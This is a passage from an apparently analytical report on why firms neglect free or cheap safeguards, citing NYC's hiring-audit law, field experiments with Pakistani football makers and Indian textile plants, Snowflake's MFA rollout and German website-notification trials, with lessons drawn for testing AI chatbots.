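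Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and consult the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 possible violations.

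The department lacked technical staff, as it said, but it seldom asked for help from the technology office, which could have provided it. The department may not have had the staff time to use that help, or it may have given other laws priority. It is similarly hard to tell whether a company that ignores a free testing tool lacks the capacity to use it or the incentive.

The department has since gained money, staff, and a research and analytics division under a new mayor and commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Commissioner Sam Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers.

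There are fewer signs of enforcement under Local Law 144. Gerchick's team knew of no enforcement action when their paper appeared in June 2025. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a legal summary from August, covers the Comptroller's findings but mentions no fines since then. In November WilmerHale was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, which suggests that lawyers, at least, expect the department to take more interest.

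### How much the fine is worth

An employer that uses an unaudited tool every day for a year can be fined at most $546,500, which is $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. That is far more than an audit is likely to cost, but an employer weighing the costs will multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, including the auditor's fee and staff time. This figure and the chances of a fine in the table are invented.

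| Fine if the department acts | Expected cost at a 0.1% chance | At a 1% chance | At a 10% chance | Chance at which a $20,000 audit pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (one day) | $0.50 | $5 | $50 | Never |
| $44,000 (30 days) | $44 | $440 | $4,400 | 45% |
| $546,500 (a full year) | $547 | $5,465 | $54,650 | 3.7% |

Even with the maximum fine, the employer saves money by skipping the audit unless it expects the chance of being caught to be more than about 3.7% a year. If the department would probably fine it for only 30 days, that chance would have to be close to 50% before the audit saved money. Given the department's record, the chance is probably below 1% for an employer that posts nothing.

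The employer's freedom to interpret the law reduces the expected fine further. If the employer has a 50% chance of successfully arguing that its tool is not covered, a 1% chance of investigation becomes a 0.5% chance of a fine. The expected fine for a full year's violation then falls from $5,465 to about $2,700.

Publishing a poor impact ratio can also help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. If doing so raised the yearly chance of a $1 million lawsuit by two percentage points, it would add $20,000 to the expected cost of complying, as much as the audit itself. The chance of a full-year fine would then have to exceed 7.3% for complying to be cheaper than not complying. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise some clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing a poor ratio.

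The federal part of that risk may have shrunk. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former head of the federal equal employment agency, describes the Trump administration's attack on the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Applicants can still sue. Connecticut has tried to encourage employers to test. From October 2027, its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. A good test could therefore help an employer in court, but the state does not require one.

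### Why so few employers published an audit

The audits give some support to the capacity explanation. Most employers rent their hiring tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the model or the data the vendor trained it on. Auditors have also had trouble getting the data they needed. The law places its duties on employers alone, partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), a lawyer says that courts are letting some discrimination claims against vendors go ahead, but that the employer remains responsible too.

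An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without examining the model, using only the tool's outputs and the applicants' sex and race. If some of this data is missing, the law requires the auditor to state how many applicants the calculation left out, but still allows the audit to be published. Missing data therefore helps to explain why many audits are poor, but not why so few employers have posted one.

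The cost of an audit could matter more, especially for small employers. A firm that hires five people a year might reasonably refuse to pay $20,000, and it would have too few records of its own for a meaningful test. The law reduces this problem by letting employers share an audit of the same tool, as long as each one already using it contributes its own data. Sharing should lower the cost per employer, as it does for hospitals in a system. Gerchick's team found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other large companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue.

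Cost is a much weaker explanation for the Fortune 500. These companies can afford an audit, and an industry report found that more than 98% of them use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated scoring or ranking. If the main barrier were a lack of money or skill, far more than 2% of them should have published an audit. Some of the rest must have tools that the law doesn't cover. For those whose tools it does cover, the small expected fine and the legal risk of publishing are more plausible reasons for not publishing.

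The low number of reports is therefore poor evidence that employers would ignore a serious penalty. The city set a penalty for not testing, but the expected penalty remained small. If the department now starts to investigate employers that have posted nothing, and audits stay as expensive as before, a surge in new reports would show that weak incentives, rather than limited capacity, had held those employers back. Some of those employers could still be complying only on paper.

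The city would need to know which employers use covered tools to properly measure their response to the law. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. An employer that considered itself exempt could still decline to register. Wright and colleagues propose closing this gap by extending the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

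## Free improvements that factories did not adopt

Two field experiments, one on football makers in Pakistan and one on textile plants in India, come closer than any study of AI deployers to separating weak incentives from limited capacity. In each, researchers changed something for randomly chosen firms going about their usual business and compared them with the rest. Both experiments concerned profitable improvements that firms had failed to adopt, though neither concerned safety. A firm may skip testing its chatbot because customers bear most of the harm. That explanation doesn't apply to these factories, which pay for all the material they waste.

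### A better way to cut pentagons

The city of Sialkot in Pakistan makes about 30 million footballs a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, counted 135 manufacturers there, with a median of 25 employees. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. Workers cut them from sheets of artificial leather with a hydraulic press and a die, a metal shape that works like a pastry cutter. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutting them wastes only about 8% of a sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20% to 24%.

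The researchers hired a consultant to find a cheaper method, but he failed. One of them then noticed an unfamiliar cutting pattern in an online video of a Chinese factory, and they had a die made to match it. They later learned that the pattern was the tightest packing of pentagons known to mathematicians. Cutters got about 275 pentagons from each sheet with the new die, up from about 250 with the old one.

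For the median firm, the new die reduced total costs by about 1%, or 0.8% if the firm compensated its cutters for working more slowly. This saving mattered because profit margins were only about 8%. The median saving was $413 a month per firm, or about $149 per cutter. Adopting the die cost at most about $208 per cutter, including changes to later stages of production, so the median firm could recover the cost in 43 days.

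In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash, the cost of a die, and gave 79 firms nothing. Firms that received the die also got a blueprint and a demonstration, which continued until the firm's own cutter could get 272 pentagons from a sheet. No cutter needed more than three sheets.

Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had used the die to make more than 1,000 balls. The other 30 had the die and a worker who had shown he could use it, and they would have kept all of the savings. Neither a lack of capacity nor a weak incentive for the firm is a good explanation for why they used it so little.

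One firm that had received nothing was much keener, buying 32 of the new dies in the same 15 months. It was among the largest in the city and paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a performance bonus, whereas more than 90% of firms paid theirs by the piece.

### Why the cutters objected

Under piece rates, a cutter earned nothing extra for saving leather, and the new die slowed him down. In later tests, cutters averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with it, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old die. If pentagons take up a third of a cutter's time, as the researchers assumed, taking 27% longer to cut them would reduce his hourly earnings by about 8%. A cutter who feared that the pentagons would take twice as long would have expected to lose 25%.

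The owner could easily have made up the difference, because cutting labour was less than 1% of the cost of a ball. Even if cutting pentagons had taken twice as long, paying for the extra time would have used up only about 0.15 percentage points of the 1% saving. Few owners offered to do this. Of 18 firms asked why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling.

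Some cutters also misled their employers. One owner believed that the die produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. His cutter privately told the survey team that he could get 10 to 12 extra, but when the owner asked, the cutter again said two to four. The owner then had him cut a sheet on the spot, and the cutter got 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die.

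Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners listened to cutters, who had an obvious reason to object. In the model, a new die may be slower and save nothing, slower but save material, or faster. Owner and cutter both want to reject the first type and adopt the third, so the cutter's advice is usually worth following. They disagree only about the second, which an owner who follows the cutter's advice will miss.

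The adoption of an earlier die fits this account. In the 1990s, Sialkot's firms began to use a die that cut two pentagons at once, which let cutters work faster and earn more per hour. All 14 owners who remembered how long adoption took said it was less than six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. The owners were recalling events from some 20 years earlier, but their answers suggest that the firms could change tools quickly when workers also gained.

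### What a month's pay changed

In September 2013, the researchers began a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making footballs. They reminded every firm about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 firms chosen at random, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one-off payments of $150 to a cutter and $120 to a printer, roughly a month's earnings for each. They included printers because the new die slightly changed the printing process, and some printers feared it would slow them down too. To collect the full amount, the workers had to show the owner within about a month that they could work competently with the new die.

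| | Reminder and offer of payment | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms assigned | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet using it | 13 | 13 |
| Of these, accepted the payment offer | 8 | – |
| Of these, adopted the die within six months | 5 | 0 |

One firm in the reminder-only group adopted the die in the following six months.

Offering the payment made firms 32 percentage points more likely to use the die, with a standard error of 12 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 56 points. Because the sample was so small, the researchers also calculated what they would have found under each of the nearly 26 million ways of assigning the firms to the two groups. None would have produced a larger early effect. About a year after the payments, the estimate was 27 points, and 6% of the possible assignments would have produced a more extreme result,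 or 12% on a stricter measure of adoption. The early effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size and duration are much less certain.

Atkin and colleagues estimated that making the die cheaper to adopt would, by itself, have raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points. The estimate assumes that adoption depended only on the owner's costs and benefits, and that owners gave the die at least a 5% chance of working as described. The payments came to $320 per firm, including $50 towards the owner's expenses, which was less than the median firm would save in a month by using the die.

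The reminder cannot explain the difference either, because both groups received it. The offer of money may have convinced some owners that the researchers believed in the die. The researchers think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out. The experiment also combined the payment with the explanation to the owner, so it does not show how much the explanation alone would have achieved.

A one-off payment could not compensate a cutter for years of slower work, so it probably succeeded because it gave him a reason to show the owner what the die could do, after which it was much harder to discourage the owner from adopting it. One cutter, who seems to have foreseen this, turned the money down because it was "not worth all the tensions in future", and his firm did not take part.

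Owners could have made a similar offer. When the researchers asked why they had not, the most common answer, from six of 18, was that workers would come to expect more such payments. Others thought workers would see the offer as unfair, and some had not thought of making one. Firms also seldom changed their pay rates. Ten of 24 left their head cutter's rate unchanged for 13 months, while prices rose by 8.4%.

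Atkin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one technology in one industry, and that they gave firms little help after the demonstration. A seller with money at stake might have worked harder to persuade the cutters. But the researchers point out that non-profit and public bodies often develop useful technologies without a strong financial reason to promote them. Some free AI testing tools, such as Inspect, come from such bodies.

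### Indian plants that did not know what they were missing

The second experiment gave firms advice and practical help instead of a tool. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, offered free management consulting to randomly chosen plants belonging to large Indian textile firms. The experiment covered about 20 plants, and the firms had around 300 employees on average, according to Bloom's 2011 policy brief. An international consulting firm first diagnosed problems in a plant, then spent four months helping its managers adopt better practices, such as recording the causes of defects and tracking stock. The comparison plants received only the diagnosis.

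The practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the firms that received the help had opened more plants. The exact productivity gain is uncertain, since an earlier version of the paper put it at 11%, but either figure would be a large gain from fairly ordinary record-keeping and organisation.

The owners had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information about them. According to *Does Management Matter?*, a summary from NBER, the American economic research organisation that issued the early version, firms had often never heard of the practices or did not appreciate how they could improve performance. Competition had not driven badly managed firms out of business.

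However, plants that received only the diagnosis increased their use of the recommended practices by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 38 points for those that received the full four months of help. The consultants supplied skilled labour and persistent attention as well as information, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference reflected limited capacity and how much reflected managers who still doubted the advice. A free library of testing tools offers even less than the diagnosis did, because nobody visits the firm to find out what is wrong.

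Bloom and three of his co-authors returned to the firms about nine years after the experiment. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, published in 2020, they reported that the plants that received the full help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Among the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left or that directors lacked time. A small deployer could lose its testing routine in the same way if its only trained tester leaves.

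### When the firm gains and its employees lose

Owners in both countries misjudged a profitable improvement, but for different reasons. The Indian owners lacked knowledge that outsiders could supply. In Sialkot, outsiders supplied the knowledge and the tool, but owners relied on cutters who stood to lose if the firm used the tool. The adoption condition used for the heater firm treats a firm as a single decision-maker that compares its own costs and benefits, so it can predict adoption even when the people who would carry out the practice have good reason to resist.

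Neither experiment involved an AI team, so applying the result to one is an inference. Suppose a bank judges a product team on whether its new chatbot launches by 1 March. Testing the chatbot on the bank's own cases would take three weeks and might reveal faults that take another month to fix. The bank would benefit from finding a data leak before its customers do, but the team would miss its deadline, and its members may have moved to other projects by the time a leak occurs. The team also knows the system best, so senior managers are likely to believe it if it says a quick check is enough. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed described superficial testing under similar timetables. Free software would not change the team's reasons for avoiding tests, and a larger fine for the bank would change them only if managers judged the team differently. The bank could instead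 move the deadline when tests find a serious fault, or give the team credit for finding one. It would also need to check the quality of the tests, which is harder than counting the pentagons cut from a sheet because the team can choose tests it knows the chatbot will pass.

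## The Snowflake breaches: a free login check left off

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone app or a touch on a security key, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone. Microsoft found that MFA blocked 99.9% of attempts to take over accounts on its services, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. Like the new die in Sialkot, MFA was free and worked well, but many firms didn't use it.

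Companies use Snowflake's systems to store and analyse large amounts of data. From April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter some of these companies' accounts, then tried to sell the data and extort the companies. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant warned roughly 165 organisations that they might have been exposed, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024). The customers that reported breaches included the bank Santander and Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake introduces mandatory multifactor authentication following recent cyberattacks* (2024) reports that a seller claimed to have 560 million Ticketmaster records.

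Mandiant found that the affected accounts did not require a second login step or restrict logins to trusted locations. Many still used passwords set as long as four years earlier. At least 79.7% of the accounts the criminals used had login details that had already leaked, mostly through malware on computers outside Snowflake. Snowflake said that no flaw in its product had caused the breaches.

### Who could switch the check on

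Before July 2024, Snowflake offered no setting that let a firm turn the check on for all its users. The breaches therefore don't show that these firms had the capacity and lacked the incentive, even though a bank of Santander's size has plenty of security staff and much of the harm from a leak falls on the people whose details it contains.

Each user had to enrol individually. In iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), a chief information officer who used to administer Snowflake accounts describes repeatedly asking colleagues to enrol, because he could turn the check on only for himself. Snowflake's *July 01-03, 2024 — 8.24 Release Notes* (2024) announced a setting that let administrators require enrolment.

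Administrators could work around the problem. A company could make staff log in through its own central system and require the second step there. Snowflake's *January 29-30, 2024 — 8.4 Release Notes* (2024) describes a preview feature that let administrators restrict which login methods an account accepted, so from that month a company with a central system could steer its staff away from passwords. In a programmers' forum thread, *how to ensure that users are enrolled in mfa*, one answer suggests giving new users no access to data until a script confirms that they have enrolled. These methods took more skill and effort than changing a setting, though a large bank could presumably have managed them.

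Again, the people who had to act were not the ones who stood to gain most. A user who enrolled accepted a small nuisance at every login to prevent a loss that would fall mainly on the company and its customers. The administrator had more reason to care but could only send reminders. Snowflake could have added the setting earlier, but it would also have borne only part of the harm from a customer's stolen password. It released the setting about six weeks after it learned of the attacks, so the work was either fairly easy or already well advanced. The breaches probably made it more urgent.

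### What the check would have disrupted

Requiring the check for every account at once would have stopped some companies' software from working. Many Snowflake accounts belong to programs, such as one that copies each day's sales into a report overnight, and a program can't answer a prompt on a phone. Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said in Runtime's *Snowflake CEO* that these automated accounts made the problem more complex than throwing a switch.

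The login check could be hard to turn on for people's accounts too. Some business reporting tools could log in only with a username and password. Snowflake (2025) interviewed more than 100 customers about the obstacles, and they asked for a way to handle these tools and for permission to use the login checks their companies had already approved. Snowflake's own check had relied on a single outside service, Duo.

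Converting programs that log in with passwords can take far more time than enrolling employees in the login check. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 500 employees who use Snowflake and 40 such programs. If each employee takes ten minutes to enrol, that takes about 83 hours. If an engineer needs two eight-hour days to convert and test each program, that takes 640 hours. The company could enrol its employees first and convert the programs later, but it would have to find out which accounts belonged to programs, and the programs' passwords would remain a weak point until then.

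The case therefore supports the incentive explanation less clearly than the size of the victims suggests. The old passwords are better evidence for it than the missing login check, because a company could change a password without any new feature from Snowflake. But a company that didn't know its passwords had leaked would have underestimated the risk, which is an information barrier. The case also includes only accounts that criminals entered, and there seems to be no published count of how many other customers were using the check at the time, so we can't tell from the breaches how common the neglect was.

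### From reminders to a requirement

Snowflake first tried to persuade people to use the login check. In the summer of 2024, its website began prompting them to enrol, although they could dismiss the message for three days at a time. In July, Snowflake announced the new setting that let administrators require enrolment and exempt automated accounts, but customers had to turn it on themselves. Snowflake also announced a free scanner that showed which users had not enrolled.

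Next, Snowflake changed the default for new accounts. It had promised to enforce the check in accounts created from October 2024, but in October it only began letting customers opt in. It made the check the default in January 2025 and removed the opt-out in February, though an administrator could still override it by writing a separate login rule.

Existing customers took much longer. In December 2024, Snowflake announced it would block all password-only logins by November 2025. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives the later timetable.

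| Requirement | Original date | Revised dates |
|---|---|---|
| All employees use the check on Snowflake's own website | August 2025 at the latest | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| All employees use it in other tools too | August 2025 | August to October 2026 |
| Automated accounts stop using passwords | November 2025 | August to October 2026 |

Snowflake attributed the last extension to customers' complaints that the original dates were hard to meet. Part of the obstacle was clearly technical, because Snowflake had to add new login methods and a substitute for passwords in tools that could not handle the check. The delay alone wouldn't prove that the work was hard, since a company that sees little benefit in the check will also ask for more time. In early 2026 Snowflake added a tool that identifies the users and programs still relying on passwords. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication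 Hub* (2026) says customers can also use the tool to request an extension.

By September 2026 the last stage was reaching customers. Keboola, a data company that runs on Snowflake, set dates between 7 and 14 September for the accounts it operates (*Action Required*, 2026). It had moved the dates from August to avoid the holidays, and it warned that any job still using a password would fail. Snowflake was due to finish in October, except for accounts that had extensions or were exempt, such as free trials. Snowflake does not appear to have confirmed that it finished on time, or to have published the share of users with the login check before and after the change.

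### Free keys and compulsory checks

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is a free online library of software written in Python. Someone who takes over an author's account can add malicious code to a program that thousands of people download. In July 2022, PyPI (2022) offered 4,000 free physical security keys, supplied by Google, to the authors and maintainers of its most downloaded 1% of projects, about 3,500 out of 350,000. Each person could claim two keys, so there were enough for 2,000 people. Recipients had to live in one of 11 countries and could not already have turned on the login check.

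PyPI announced at the same time that it would soon require the check for these projects, and it later did. Maintainers who claimed the free keys knew that a requirement was coming, so we can't tell from the offer whether free keys alone would have been enough. OpenSSF reported that many maintainers turned on the check and claimed keys, but neither OpenSSF nor PyPI's announcement gives the numbers before and after the offer.

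Maintainers could already use a free phone app, so lack of equipment was probably not the main barrier. Some objected that they were unpaid volunteers facing growing demands. OpenSSF considered this objection reasonable because people who use open-source software rarely pay for it. A free key does not reward maintainers for the extra work.

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, published better figures. It had also given keys to the maintainers of important projects before March 2023, when it began requiring the check group by group. McKay (2023) reports that contributors had 45 days to enrol, after which they would face the requirement whenever they tried to log in.

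GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the code contributors who were told in 2023 that they had to use two-factor authentication enrolled. Among all active contributors, including those not yet required to enroll, its use rose by 54%. This is a relative increase, so a starting share of 20%, for example, would have risen to about 31%.

The 95% is high partly because people who refused would lose access to their accounts. Still, nearly all of these contributors were able to use the check, so a lack of skill can't explain why most of those without it hadn't turned it on earlier. GitHub had also made the check easier to use by redesigning enrolment and prompting users, 28 days after they enrolled, to confirm that their settings worked. The prompt helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost login method. Requests for help with the check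 fell by a third, even though more people were using it. GitHub reported no comparison group that got the easier process without the requirement, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

A GitHub contributor usually had only one account to protect, whereas a large Snowflake customer might have to rebuild dozens of connections between programs. This may be why GitHub could give people 45 days while Snowflake's customers needed more than two years.

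### How defaults and requirements change the decision

Turning the login check on by default makes it less dependent on a customer's skill or motivation. Previously, a Snowflake customer was unprotected until its users enrolled one by one. In a new account with the check on by default, someone has to learn how to turn it off. The customer has less setup work, which lowers the capacity barrier. A manager who has never thought about the risk also gets the protection without having to be convinced it is worth the effort. A default uses the reliance on routine that Chayes and Chayes noticed in officials.

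But a default does little when a customer finds the check hard to adopt. If the customer's reporting tool can log in only with a password, its administrator will probably override the default right away. A supplier's requirement is stronger because a customer that doesn't comply loses access. New York City has to find the employers that ignore its audit law, but Snowflake's software can automatically reject every password-only login. Insurers can also require the check, but they can't enforce it at each login.

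Suppliers, however, may lose customers they lock out, which helps to explain why Snowflake kept extending its deadlines. Others have been slow to offer even the setting that lets administrators require the check. Touil (2026), in *Resend Adds Team MFA Enforcement*, reports that the email-sending service Resend introduced one only in December 2026. Large suppliers can change the practice of more customers at once. Microsoft will stop supporting codes sent by text message or phone call from February 2027, because criminals can trick people into revealing them. Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026) tells staff and students who rely on such codes to switch by then.

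### Why an evaluation is harder to make a default

A login check is much the same for a bank as for a shop, so the supplier can write it once. Its software can also detect whether each user has passed. Snowflake could ask a Santander employee for a second proof of identity without knowing anything about Santander's loans. The rollout slowed down where Snowflake needed to know which of a customer's accounts belonged to programs and which tools they used.

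Evaluating the heater firm's chatbot requires local knowledge from the start. The vendor could still switch on a standard set of hostile prompts for every client and automatically save conversations for review. It could also stop the chatbot from opening an order until the shopper supplies the order number and a matching email address. That last default would reduce the risk of leaks even if the firm never ran a test.

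The vendor could go further and refuse to launch a chatbot until the firm had uploaded 50 test questions with correct answers. Its software could count the questions but couldn't check whether they covered the cases most likely to go wrong. A hurried engineer might upload 50 questions about opening hours, and the software would allow the launch. To prevent this, the vendor would have to pay someone to read the questions and compare them with the firm's policies and complaints, which is much of the work that a default was supposed to save.

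## A randomised trial of warnings to website owners

A company that doesn't know its passwords have leaked won't change them, however skilled or careful its staff are. In July 2019, researchers in Germany began writing to about 4,000 website owners who were breaking a privacy rule. They chose at random what each message said, who sent it, and whether it came by email or post. The experiment shows how much a warning helps, and how much more owners do when it mentions a fine.

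### The fault and the messages

Many websites use Google Analytics to record what visitors do. German regulators and a court in Dresden held that website owners must switch on a feature that shortens each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a device online, before Google stores it. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found that 12.7% of them used Google Analytics without this feature.

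Owners could fix the problem by changing a setting or a line of code, and the service kept working afterwards. But if an owner typed "anonymizeIP" instead of "anonymizeIp", Google's code ignored the instruction without any warning.

The trial covered 4,594 owners, who ran 4,754 sites. The researchers left out public bodies, which did not face fines under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They sent nothing to 589 owners and divided the rest into 18 groups. The messages came from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. One version said only that the fault harmed visitors' privacy, another said it broke the GDPR, and the last also mentioned fines of up to 4% of yearly turnover.

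The table gives the percentage of owners in each group who had fixed the fault about a month later, before any reminder, with the confidence interval. Each email group had about 147 owners and each letter group about 293.

| Medium and sender | Privacy only | Breaks the law | Breaks the law, with fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, private citizen | 20.2 ± 7.5 | 36.2 ± 8.2 | 35.7 ± 8.3 |
| Email, computer scientists | 18.0 ± 7.5 | 37.6 ± 8.3 | 39.0 ± 8.5 |
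| Email, law group | 34.4 ± 8.3 | 34.4 ± 8.3 | 47.7 ± 8.3 |
| Letter, private citizen | 30.8 ± 5.6 | 49.5 ± 5.8 | 51.6 ± 5.8 |
| Letter, computer scientists | 31.5 ± 5.6 | 45.4 ± 5.9 | 48.1 ± 5.8 |
| Letter, law group | 37.5 ± 5.8 | 44.4 ± 5.8 | 60.6 ± 5.6 |
| All senders | 30.4 ± 2.6 | 43.4 ± 2.8 | 49.9 ± 2.8 |

Among owners who received no message, 7.0% (± 2.4) fixed the fault in the same period.

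The researchers then sent reminders, and after two months 56.6% of notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of those who were not notified. By mistake, every reminder letter from the law group mentioned the fine, whatever the owner's first letter had said, so the figures from before the reminders are a better test of the wording.

### What the warning of a fine added

The privacy message alone raised the share of owners who fixed the fault by 23 percentage points. Citing the law added another 13 points, and mentioning the fine added 6.5, each plus or minus about four points.

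The 23-point effect may partly reflect fear of legal trouble, because a letter from a law department looks serious whatever its content. The emails in which computer scientists mentioned only privacy come closest to testing the effect of information alone. They raised the rate by 11 points, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

Mentioning the fine made a clear difference only when the law group sent the message. It added 16 points for that group's letters and 13 for its emails, but less than three for messages from anyone else. The difference between two email groups has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the evidence for this pattern is much stronger for letters. Maass and colleagues suggest that owners considered whether the sender could and would make trouble for them.

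The experiment changed what owners knew about the law and the fine, which applied equally to owners who received no message. A penalty has little effect on someone who hasn't heard of it or assumes nobody will notice a violation. Owners also learned from the messages that somebody had noticed theirs, which probably made a fine seem more likely. An employer that ignores New York's audit law seldom receives such a message, because its hiring tool is much harder to check from outside than a website's privacy setting.

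Many owners did not know about the problem. Of those who answered a later survey, 59% had heard of the feature, but only 13% had known that it was missing from their own site. About a fifth had not known that their site used Google Analytics. Lack of information was not the only barrier, though, because the 13% had known about the fault and left it alone. The researchers also asked 54 owners why they still hadn't fixed it, and owners could give several reasons. Twenty-two said they had been unaware of the problem, 20 said they did not know how to fix it, 12 called it a low priority and ten said they had not found the time.

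Of the owners who complied, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether. For someone who never looked at the visitor statistics, this was the easiest remedy.

### The effect of the self-check tool

Every message included a link to a free online tool that owners could use to check whether the fault was still there. Because all the notified owners received the link, the trial can't measure the tool's effect. About 68% of the owners who fixed the fault had used the tool, compared with 20% of those who didn't fix it, but owners who meant to fix the fault had more reason to use the tool.

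Of the owners who rated it in the survey, 87% found it helpful, and some said it made them trust the message. But an earlier experiment, *Make notifications great again* (Çetin et al., 2017), did vary whether people received a tool for checking a security fault, and found no statistically significant effect on how many fixed the fault.

*Quantifying Mechanisms behind Cookie Consent (Non-)Compliance* (Soldner, 2023) describes a later experiment at ETH Zürich that tested more directly whether help improves compliance. Soldner's team wrote to more than 3,000 websites that seemed to break European rules on cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors. Some received a report of their violations, some a link to a free tool for auditing their own site, and some both, while a control group received nothing. After two weeks, none of the three notified groups had visibly improved compared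 with the control group.

That result is provisional, because the experiment was still running and the automated scans gave very different counts from day to day. The cookie problems were also harder to fix. Soldner estimated that fixing them would take an hour to a day, compared with five minutes to an hour for the German setting.

### Campaigns with weaker and stronger pressure

Earlier researchers had mostly told people about security faults without threatening a penalty. *Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, reports a campaign that began in January 2016 and covered 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most used old versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and needed an update. Another 925, all among the world's 10,000 most popular sites, had flaws in their own code that a programmer had to repair.

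The campaign's main difficulty was getting recipients to read the warnings. They opened only 5.8% of the reports, but owners fixed about 40% of the sites whose reports were opened. The notices made more difference to the popular sites than to the WordPress sites, even though the popular sites were harder to repair. Recipients at the popular sites opened more of the reports and probably had more technical staff, while many WordPress owners would have installed the update without a warning.

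Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations about faults such as misconfigured firewalls (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). Their messages also helped, but Stock and colleagues describe the overall effect as low. Maass and colleagues report that 46% of respondents to Li's survey had already known about the fault and 16% had already tried to fix it.

Internet providers have put much stronger pressure on customers whose devices carry malicious software. Some providers use a "walled garden", which restricts an infected customer's connection to a few pages that explain the problem. One medium-sized provider did this to 1,208 household customers in 2017. The first two times, customers could easily release themselves, and about two-thirds did. Even so, 71% cleaned up the infection during their first time in the walled garden.

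A walled garden makes the warning almost impossible to overlook and also penalises customers who ignore it, so a high success rate doesn't show which of the two worked. Pressure also seems to achieve little unless customers know what to do. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) studied 220 customers with Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras, and randomly assigned some of them to different notices. The right steps varied from device to device, and no automatic tool could carry them out. In a comparison of notices for infections like these, customers in a walled garden who received the provider's old instructions did not do measurably better than those who received no notice. Customers in a walled garden who received rewritten instructions had shorter infections.

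In *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, Utz, Michels and colleagues monitored 159,035 websites with faults such as a missing privacy policy, and emailed most of their owners in November 2021. Half of the emails mentioned possible fines, and this made no significant difference. However, the researchers could deliver an email for only 55.5% of the sites they tried to notify. They also introduced themselves as scientists running a study, which may have made a fine seem remote.

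In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues notified the owners of 581 German websites that hackers had altered to redirect visitors to fake shops. Some emails warned that the hosting company might block the site, and others warned that the site's reputation would suffer. Neither warning worked significantly better than a neutral message. After eight weeks, 58% of the sites still had the problem. Many of the owners interviewed had overlooked the emails or taken them for spam.

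| Campaign | Pressure | Work needed | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress flaws, 2016 | None | Install an update | 25–27% in a month | 23% |
| Flaws in a site's own code, 2016 | None | Write a repair | 9–17% in a month | 2% |
| Google Analytics, 2019, privacy only | None stated | Change a setting | 30% in a month | 7% |
| Google Analytics, 2019, with fine | Fine mentioned | Change a setting | 50% in a month | 7% |
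| Missing cookie notice, 2021, no fine mentioned | Law mentioned | Add a consent notice | 3.3% in a week | 2.4% |
| Missing cookie notice, 2021, with fine | Fine mentioned | Add a consent notice | 3.9% in a week | 2.4% |
| Infected devices, 2017 | Restricted connection | Remove malware | 71% in first quarantine | No comparison |

These campaigns differed in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of pressure. Only groups within the same trial allow a fair comparison. Comparing notified owners with a control group shows the effect of the notice, comparing two wordings shows the effect of the threat, and comparing owners with and without a tool shows the effect of the tool.

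### From a setting to a routine
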